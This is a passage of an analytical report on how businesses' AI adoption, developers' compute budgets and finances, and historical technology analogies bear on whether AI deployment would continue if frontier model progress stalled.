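The lowest estimate comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6% said yes, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs. Its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily.

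The highest figure for business use comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of respondents work for organizations that regularly use AI in at least one business function. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the share of organizations at 88%, the same as McKinsey's result for 2025.

### Why the estimates differ

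The Census Bureau counts every business equally, regardless of size. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives their average AI use rate over six recent surveys as 40.7%, compared with 21% to 24% for firms with fewer than 50 employees. McKinsey's sample leans toward large companies. More than a third of its respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

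Firm size doesn't explain all of the difference between surveys. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked executives about AI and estimated that 78% of US workers were at firms that used it, while the Census figure was about 18%. Allen thinks differences in firm size account for much of this gap. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighting Census answers from almost the same months by employment raised the 18% only to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points.

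The rest must come from things like how the questions are worded and who answers them. Only about 10% of businesses respond to the Census survey, and about a tenth of respondents say they don't know whether they use AI. Allen also suggests that executives may feel some pressure to say yes.

Survey results can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services," and about 10% of businesses said yes. When it began asking about any business function, the figure rose to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, after an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence." The 24.6% figure is the last from before that change.

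Payment records, unlike surveys, don't depend on how a question is worded. Benaich cites data from the corporate-card company Ramp, in which 55.9% of US businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. But the data cover only Ramp's customers, who may not be typical, and leave out anyone using a free chatbot.

These surveys also count infrequent or limited use. Gallup's 53% includes people who open a chatbot three times a year. Of the firms that reported using AI in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Gallup's 16% figure for daily use is probably a better guide to how far deployment could still go, because a tool that someone opens every day has usually become part of the job.

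### Use during the supposed stall

News outlets reported in November 2024 that frontier models were stalling, and GPT-4.5's poor reception three months later seemed to confirm this. If customers had been waiting for better models, adoption might have slowed around then.

The Census data show the opposite. The share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services was 3.7% in September 2023. Allen's growth figures imply that it was about 5.7% a year later and 9.6% in September 2025. The share rose by two percentage points in the year before the reports and by almost four in the year that included them, although growth slowed in the spring of 2025. Businesses had also made many of their plans to use AI before the reports. EIG, a think tank, found that the share expecting to use AI within six months began to climb in August 2024, before the stall reports and OpenAI's first reasoning model.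 Actual use sped up about six months later, as one would expect if firms were carrying out those plans.

Large firms seemed to pull back in the summer of 2025. Willison recalls a chart by the investment firm Apollo, based on Census data, in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12%. Many people took it as a sign that corporate interest was fading. The survey question's wording changed that November, so the same series can't be followed any further. Under the new wording, AI use at these firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

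Gallup's results show a steadier rise. The figures below come from Gallup's pages and Kemp's quarterly reports. The earliest are Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, followed in 2026 by *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

| Quarter | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
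|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use was 4% in mid-2024. It doubled over the next year, the year of the stall reports, and almost doubled again the year after. The number of people who use AI at all is now growing slowly, but those who use it are using it more often. The share of users who use it daily rose from one in five in the second quarter of 2025 to three in ten by the third quarter of 2026.

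In McKinsey's surveys, the share of organizations using AI rose from 78% in 2024 to 88% in 2025 and 89% in 2026, so it has little room left to rise. Other answers suggest that use is getting deeper, at least in big companies. Among organizations using AI, the share scaling it across the business, rather than experimenting or running pilots, rose from 38% to 44% in a year. The share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% at smaller ones.

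The surveys disagree too much from quarter to quarter to show the effect of particular releases. The Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers about generative AI, had its strongest growth between August and November 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. Over roughly the same months, Gallup's total rose by one point. The Real-Time Population Survey also had a small dip in 2024, from 33% in August, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), to about 31% in November. The stall reports came out that November, so they are unlikely to have caused the dip.

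The Census series has the most suggestive timing. Use rose by 2.5 percentage points, to 19.8%, between November 2025 and early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then rose by 4.8 points in the five months to October, during which OpenAI and Anthropic released several much stronger models. Gallup's figures show no similar acceleration.

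Timing like this cannot prove cause in either direction. Prices were falling throughout, employers were buying licenses and training staff, and a company that signed a contract in May may have decided to do so the previous autumn. More basically, 2025 is a poor test because the products have never really stopped getting better during the period of adoption. OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but its customers still got better models because reinforcement learning was improving them quickly.

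### Use and profit

Wider use of AI has not led more companies to report higher profits. In McKinsey's survey, which ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6% credited AI with at least 5% of those earnings and described its value as significant, the same share as in 2025. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

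*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found even less effect. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The sample is more than three times the size of McKinsey's and comes largely from business surveys run by central banks, so it is probably the better guide to ordinary firms. But the data are older, and the American answers date from November 2025.

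Part of the explanation may be that a few people get most of the benefit. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, but the 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. One hour is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, and the employer gains only if that hour goes into something useful. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives who use AI do so for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so they may have little first-hand sense of what heavy users get from it.

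Profit is also an awkward measure because if every company in an industry saves the same amount, competition may force them to pass most of the savings to customers. AI also costs money, and a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs, including token charges, had led their organization to limit its use of AI.

### What companies say is in the way

Most studies find that the organization is more of an obstacle than the model. Tara Balakrishnan of the McKinsey team says the limiting factor is increasingly a company's ability to absorb change. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* describes a similar finding from Accenture, that changes to business processes lag behind the introduction of AI and that companies often fail to modernize the computer systems it has to work with. Both firms sell help with these problems, which is a reason for some caution about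 their findings.

Gallup has less to gain from the answer, and its results support the same conclusion. In August 2026, 49% of employees said their organization had introduced AI tools, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for them. Where employers had introduced AI, employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported it were 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. This is a correlation, and managers may be more supportive in jobs where AI is useful.

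Small businesses describe different obstacles. In the San Francisco Fed's *AI adoption among small businesses*, firms that wanted to use AI mentioned its cost, the time needed to train staff, and not knowing where to start. Others had decided against using AI, partly because they doubted its accuracy.

The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* attributes the expected cancellations to rising costs, unclear business value and poor control of risks. The forecast doesn't establish how many projects have failed so far.

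The best-known claim of failure, that 95% of AI pilots earned nothing, comes from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. This sample is large enough to learn what people complain about but far too small to estimate a failure rate, since 5% of 52 organizations is two or three.

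The popular version also uses the wrong denominator. About 5% of organizations had put a specialized AI tool into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit, but only about 20% had piloted one, so roughly a quarter of those that tried succeeded. The researchers blamed the failures on tools that didn't remember feedback or adapt to how a company worked. This is partly a limitation of the models, but a better scaffold could fix some of it.

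These obstacles are hard to separate in practice. A bank that needs someone to check every answer may call this a staffing or process problem, although a more reliable model would remove the need for checking. Respondents also can't know what they would have done with a model that didn't exist yet.

In McKinsey's repeated survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profit did not change between the summers of 2025 and 2026, although models improved a great deal. If weak models had been the main obstacle, one would expect at least a small rise. This indirect test is rough because many companies would have had the newest models for only a few months.

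### Whether the returns are merely late

A skeptic can read this evidence as showing that companies use AI but get little return from it. They buy it because it is cheap to try and their competitors have it, and employees like it, but financial results barely change. On this reading, a stall in frontier progress would threaten deployment, since many customers may be paying for what they hope the next model will do.

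The usual reply is that returns come late, after a company has reorganized its work, as happened with electricity. Some evidence supports this. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the 6% of respondents with the best results said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly also tended to do better commercially. Most workplaces have barely begun to reorganize. In May 2026, only 14% of employees at organizations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most see no change in how they collaborate.

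None of this establishes that reorganizing work produces the profit. Successful companies have more money to spend on redesigning their work, and McKinsey's top group is only 92 people judging their own employers. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) had already attributed the weak results to companies not building AI deeply enough into their work. A year later, a higher share of the top group had redesigned their workflows than in 2025, when 55% had, but the group had not grown.

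Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, a meaningful but modest gain. Such forecasts of AI's effects may be unreliable. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Businesses seem to be better at predicting whether they will use AI. At the start of 2025, about 9% told the Census Bureau that they planned to use it within six months, and about the same share were using it by the end of June.

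In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organization to invest more in AI over the next year, so many of them must work for companies that have not yet seen any effect on profit. Some of those companies may be patient because they are still reorganizing, which they could continue with their current models. Others may be waiting for a better model. The surveys included no question that would separate the two groups.

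## Chips and money shared by training and deployment

A business can keep using its current AI model only as long as someone has the chips and money to run it. Training a new model takes the same kinds of chips, memory and electricity as running an existing one, and the leading developers pay for both from the same revenue and investment. A compute wall could therefore disrupt deployment, but how badly depends on its cause.

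### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and they can presumably move most of it between research and serving customers. The main exception is the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to the models through their own services, because the developers may not control it. Epoch AI estimates that this compute made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025.

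Training and serving also compete for memory. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, explains that a model reads a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the entire model from high-bandwidth memory, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write. Reinforcement learning runs into the same limit because the model has to write every attempt.

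The table shows how four developers divided their spending on compute, with two periods each for OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures through 2025 come from Epoch AI, which used press reports for OpenAI and Anthropic and stock-market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's 2026 figures are a total of $8.9 billion, from Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and $2.4 billion for serving customers, from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

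| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving | Share for serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 27% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
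| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

OpenAI's spending on serving models more than quadrupled in 2025, while its spending on research and training rose by about 60%. Anthropic seems to have moved in the opposite direction, though its 2025 serving cost is only inferred from a reported profit margin. Kahn also gives a much higher figure of $9.7 billion for Anthropic's research computing in 2026, but that exceeds the company's entire compute bill for the period.

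### If more compute stopped improving models

A performance wall would free some of the chips that developers use for research. If Anthropic had used all of its research compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, it could have handled about 3.7 times as much usage. OpenAI could have roughly doubled its serving capacity in 2025 by doing the same. In practice, both would keep some chips for research into cheaper or more specialized models.

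22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, also expects Anthropic to sell a larger share of its compute to customers as demand for frontier training levels off. Its rough calculation for 2026 assumes that Anthropic already sells half. The filing implies that the share is only about a quarter, so it may have more room to grow than 22V assumed.

When one developer has less use for its chips, another will apparently pay to use them. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which develops its own models, now rents some of its data center capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Forlini puts Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

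Customers might use up the freed capacity fairly quickly. In June, Bogaart and colleagues summarized an Epoch AI estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, so a 3.7-fold increase in serving capacity would replace only about a year of that growth. But demand would probably grow more slowly if new models stopped leading to new uses.

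### If compute became scarce or expensive

Under a supply wall, every chip a developer keeps for training is one it can't use for customers. The memory shortage is the clearest example in 2026. According to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and phone and PC shipments each to fall about 14%.

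So far, AI companies have outbid phone and computer makers, pushing much of the shortage onto other buyers. This could still hold back some kinds of deployment. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Fewer people may be able to buy a device that can run a small model, although a cheap or old phone can still connect to a chatbot in a data center.

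AI developers are also paying more. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 include the cost of buying compute in a hurry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*; Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
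| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Staff | $1.9 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. If compute had stayed at 48% of revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less on it. The operating loss overstates the effect on Anthropic's finances, because it includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic's profit margin fell from 19% to 15%.

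Overall, Anthropic didn't raise prices to cover these costs. It estimates that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Competition evidently kept the company from passing its costs on to customers, and it had plenty of investors' money to absorb them. A developer with less cash would have had to raise prices, limit use or do less research.

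A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 may severely limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without having to import them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that advanced AI chips now need a license if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

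This is weak evidence, since it is a conditional forecast about a rule that is only a few weeks old. But it fits a supply wall, which would slow progress rather than stop it. Moonshot might also have fewer chips for its own customers. People who already run Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves would keep it but would wait longer for a better version. With fewer strong open-weight models to compete against, American developers would also have less reason to cut prices, so the rule could make AI more expensive for businesses that have never used a Chinese model.

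### Whether serving alone would pay

If frontier training stopped, a developer would need to cover its costs by selling existing models. Judging by its recent accounts, Anthropic looks able to do this. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Revenue had grown about fourteenfold in a year, while the cost of serving customers had risen 2.35-fold.

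The 15 cents may not include some sales costs. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic gives it a share of the revenue and records the payment as a separate expense. Epoch AI cites a report that these payments came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of revenue. Adding another 8 cents per dollar would still leave a large margin.

If Anthropic had done no research computing in the first half of 2026 and nothing else had changed, it would have saved about $6.5 billion. Nine-month figures from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, imply an operating loss of about $0.7 billion for the half-year. The savings would have turned that loss into a profit of about $5.8 billion, with Anthropic still paying all of its researchers.

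This calculation generously assumes that Anthropic could stop paying for the chips and that prices would not fall. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of its committed cloud spending regardless of how much customers use its models, so it would have to find customers or other companies to take the spare capacity. If customers used the models just as much but paid 36% less, the whole $5.8 billion would disappear.

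OpenAI was in a much weaker position in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion, its costs at $34 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, based on accounts that the technology writer Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. Without about $8 billion of spending on research computing, OpenAI would still have lost nearly $13 billion. It spent roughly 60 cents on serving its models for every dollar of revenue, probably in part because many of its users paid nothing.

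OpenAI's revenue has grown since then, to an annual rate that You and Bye put at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. But OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Without newer accounts, it is hard to tell whether revenue from its existing models would now cover the cost of serving them. OpenAI could presumably get closer to covering that cost by showing more advertising or limiting free use, but limiting free use would reduce deployment.

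### Whether customers would stay

A developer can't count on keeping today's revenue if it stops improving its models. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and much of its revenue is from customers who can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in that quarter. According to Kahn, Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that agree to a minimum spend over several years.

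Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a company's growth can slow when a rival has a better product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models fell behind in practical quality that summer. Many users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers. But growth of 144% in a quarter could hardly have lasted anyway, and customers forgive one bad quarter much more easily than a permanent stall. Some may have stayed because they expected the next Claude to be better.

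SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that training has become part of the cost of goods sold and that treating it as optional research is misleading. This is a good description of a company whose rivals are still improving their models. Anthropic seems to see itself this way. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI learns to help build its successors.

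If performance stopped improving for every developer, none would fall behind by giving up frontier training, but followers would catch up. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Once several companies offer the same quality, and some give their models away, prices should fall toward the cost of serving. This would benefit businesses and could speed up deployment, even as the original developers lost most of their profits.

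This hadn't happened by the first half of 2026. In *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* (Lorica, 2026), the investor Evangelos Simoudis said that open-weight models had not yet had the effect on prices he expected. Businesses that want to save money usually try smaller closed models first, and many are reluctant to use Chinese models. These preferences might give a developer some time after a stall, but its largest customers have good reason to look for savings. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue.

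### If investors withdrew

Gary Marcus (2026) thinks the money is already running out. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he argues that developers train similar models on similar data, so none can keep a technical lead for long, and that price wars then consume their profits while training grows more expensive. He cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. In the six months to November 13, share prices fell 29% at Nvidia, 35% at Oracle and 54% at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

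Nvidia is especially important because it helps finance companies that buy or rent its chips. Marcus expects Nvidia's interim chief executive to be more cautious about such deals. He also says Nscale, a cloud company, has taken on more commitments than it can afford. Nscale supplies Anthropic, so its troubles could reduce the compute available for both training and serving.

In *AI Is Slowing Down*, Zitron (2026) makes a similar case from construction costs, arguing that AI companies need at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030. He puts the total cost of 190 gigawatts of planned data centers at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, using Nvidia's estimate of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, though those inputs give $15 trillion to $19 trillion. He estimates that lenders provide barely $250 billion a year for data centers and would have to provide two to four times as much.

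These figures are a strong reason to doubt that companies will build everything they have planned. They are much weaker evidence about data centers that already exist. If a company cancels a project before construction begins, most of the money is never spent, so nobody has to earn it back.

Anthropic's accounts support only part of Marcus's argument. The $600 million reduction suggests that price competition is real, but serving costs of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue contradict his claim that the cost of running models leaves very little room for profit. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion was also less serious than it sounds, since Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of it to non-cash changes in the value of notes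 and other financing.

Marcus would reply that Anthropic has had only one profitable quarter, and that the profit depended on heavy subsidies from Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX. Anthropic's return to an operating loss in the third quarter partly supports him, although the donation charges were larger than the loss.

Anthropic's spending commitments are the more serious problem. Its amended filing lists $895.4 billion of them, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that about $448 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

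If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would fall about $12 billion short of these commitments by the end of 2030, even after using the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit that it had at the end of September. That shortfall doesn't include staff pay. For compute to stay at 58% of revenue, revenue would have to average about $180 billion a year. A stall could therefore ruin a developer even if its customers kept using its models as much as they do now.

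A buyer could still take over a bankrupt developer's models and keep selling access to them. Chips would also be worth running as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and upkeep, even if the revenue never covered the original investment. Several banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Dina reports that Broadcom will absorb losses on the deal if Anthropic defaults. The chips Broadcom had delivered could then go to someone else.

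A bust would mostly limit how much deployment could grow. New data centers and more efficient chips would arrive later or not at all, and old chips would eventually fail. Better use of the remaining hardware could make up for some of this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, although some of that gain may have come from newer chips.

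People who rely on free chatbots could lose access or face tight limits, because investors would no longer cover the cost. Businesses that depend on a single closed model could face a sudden price rise or a change of owner. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips would notice little at first, and one that runs it on rented chips might even pay less, since fewer developers would be bidding for them.

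## Historical comparisons and models of a halted frontier

Frontier AI has never stopped improving for long enough to show how businesses would respond. OpenAI's customers kept getting better products even while its pretraining stalled between 2023 and 2025. Predictions of the effects of a lasting halt therefore have to rely on the history of other technologies or on economic models.

### Electricity in the factory

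The most common comparison comes from the economic historian Paul David. The economist Robert Solow had said in 1987 that you could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in 1990 that the same had once been true of the dynamo, or electric generator.

Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Electric motors supplied about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one (Devine, 1983).

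David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute much of the delay to existing factories, which owners had little reason to scrap while they still worked. In a steam-powered plant, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Early electric motors often just turned sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive.

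When companies built new plants in the 1920s, they could give each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Managers could also change one section without shutting down the rest.

For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to inputs of labor and capital, grew less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. David and Wright think the surge came from electricity combined with changes in the labor market. Mass immigration had ended, and real industrial wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labor more efficiently.

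Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. The historian Nicholas Crafts found that its effect in Britain was noticeable only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy (described in IMF 2025).

The history of electrification supports the claim that AI deployment could continue without frontier progress, because much of the gain from electricity came from rearranging factories around it. But electricity kept improving as it spread. Power stations became much more efficient between 1910 and 1920, and factories switched in large numbers only after the price of power had fallen substantially. The closest equivalent in AI is the falling price of a given level of capability, and that price could keep falling for a while after frontier progress halts.

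Computers are a worse match because they became far more powerful as businesses adopted them. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) puts the improvement under Moore's law at about 40% a year. There may be no good historical match. Economists classify electricity and computers as general purpose technologies, and their usual definition requires that such a technology keep improving. A technology that stopped improving early would probably never have been classified as one.

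The length of the delay may not apply to AI either. A company can adopt AI without constructing a new building, so it might reorganize much faster than a factory owner in 1910. David later defended the comparison between electricity and computers against critics who thought the two had little in common. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) estimates that the economy took 40 years to absorb electricity and 20 to absorb computers.

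### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization can look like failure while it is under way. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute this to how statisticians count investment. When a company buys a machine, the national accounts record both the cost and a new asset, but they often record only the cost when the company spends the same amount on retraining staff and redesigning procedures.

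Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning how the company works, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the company has also produced something valuable. If the new procedures then raise output to 110, measured productivity jumps by 22%, although the real improvement since the start is 10%. The error in measured productivity dips and then rises, forming a J-shaped curve.

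Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden assets. If investors value a company's computers at more than their cost, the excess may reflect the training and procedures that came with them. They found that, with these assets included, US productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official statistics therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years, long after most companies had bought their first computers. The effect of AI was still small in 2018.

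If AI follows the same pattern, companies have already paid for some gains that official statistics don't yet show, and a halt at the frontier wouldn't take these away. But weak productivity figures are equally consistent with delayed gains and with no gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention economist Robert Gordon's rival view that the promise of current technology is unfounded. Share prices are also hard to interpret during an investment boom, since a high price may reflect hopes for future models more than anything a company has built.

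### Whether organizations or models set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the decision to adopt those products. Each has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and they expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

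In a set of slides, Narayanan uses figures from a 2024 survey study by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming to illustrate the gap between having a technology and relying on it. About 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The economists estimated that this use raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% for each hour of use.

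Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when they announced a new research organization. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want to find out whether trials could safely be made faster, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers.

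Their position implies that a halt would do the economy little harm at first, because organizations would still be catching up with what existing models can do. They do not forecast a compute wall.

The opposing view is that capable AI itself removes many of the obstacles. AI Frontiers explains that AI, unlike electricity or steam, might automate compliance work and help companies get regulatory approval. A good enough agent could also connect itself to a company's old computer systems, or use the existing software as an employee would, so the company would have less to reorganize. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes too large to compare with those from ordinary technology. *Thoughts by a non-economist* raises the milder possibility that adoption will be uneven, and that abilities models already have will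 come into use suddenly.

Some obstacles are work that nobody has done yet, such as rewriting old software, cleaning up records or drafting a safety case. Better agents could plausibly do this work. Other obstacles are decisions that people have made, such as a law that requires a doctor's signature or a union agreement on staffing. A more capable model might write a better argument for changing these rules, but it couldn't change them itself. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023) gives the example of the London Underground, which still pays its train drivers close to twice the national median wage, decades after engineers developed the technology to replace them at least partly.

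This disagreement affects how much a halt at the frontier would slow adoption. If organizations are slow for their own reasons, freezing the models would barely affect adoption for years. If adoption depends on better agents, a halt would slow it too, and some companies would be stuck with obstacles that the next model would have removed. McKinsey's finding that no more companies reported profits from AI in 2026 than in 2025 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view somewhat better, but people began giving agents long jobs in large numbers only in 2026. A clearer test, proposed in AI Frontiers, is whether adoption speeds up or levels off in heavily regulated fields such as health care.

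### A frozen model in numbers

A simple calculation shows how much room a halt would leave. Suppose a model can help with 20% of all work and saves a quarter of the time on it, and that people use it for only some of the work it could help with. The share of all working time saved is then

time saved = use × reach × saving

where use is the share of suitable work on which people actually use the model, reach is the share of all work that is suitable, and saving is the share of time saved on it. At 25% use, the result is 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 1.25% of working time.

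| Use | Model can help with 20% of work | Model can help with 40% of work |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 3.75% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 10% |

With the same model, raising use from 25% to 75% triples the time saved, to 3.75%. A better model that can help with twice as much work saves only 2.5% if use stays at 25%.

The comparison favors adoption because it triples use but only doubles reach. A model with three times the reach would also save 3.75%. The example still shows that adoption alone can produce large gains when use starts low.

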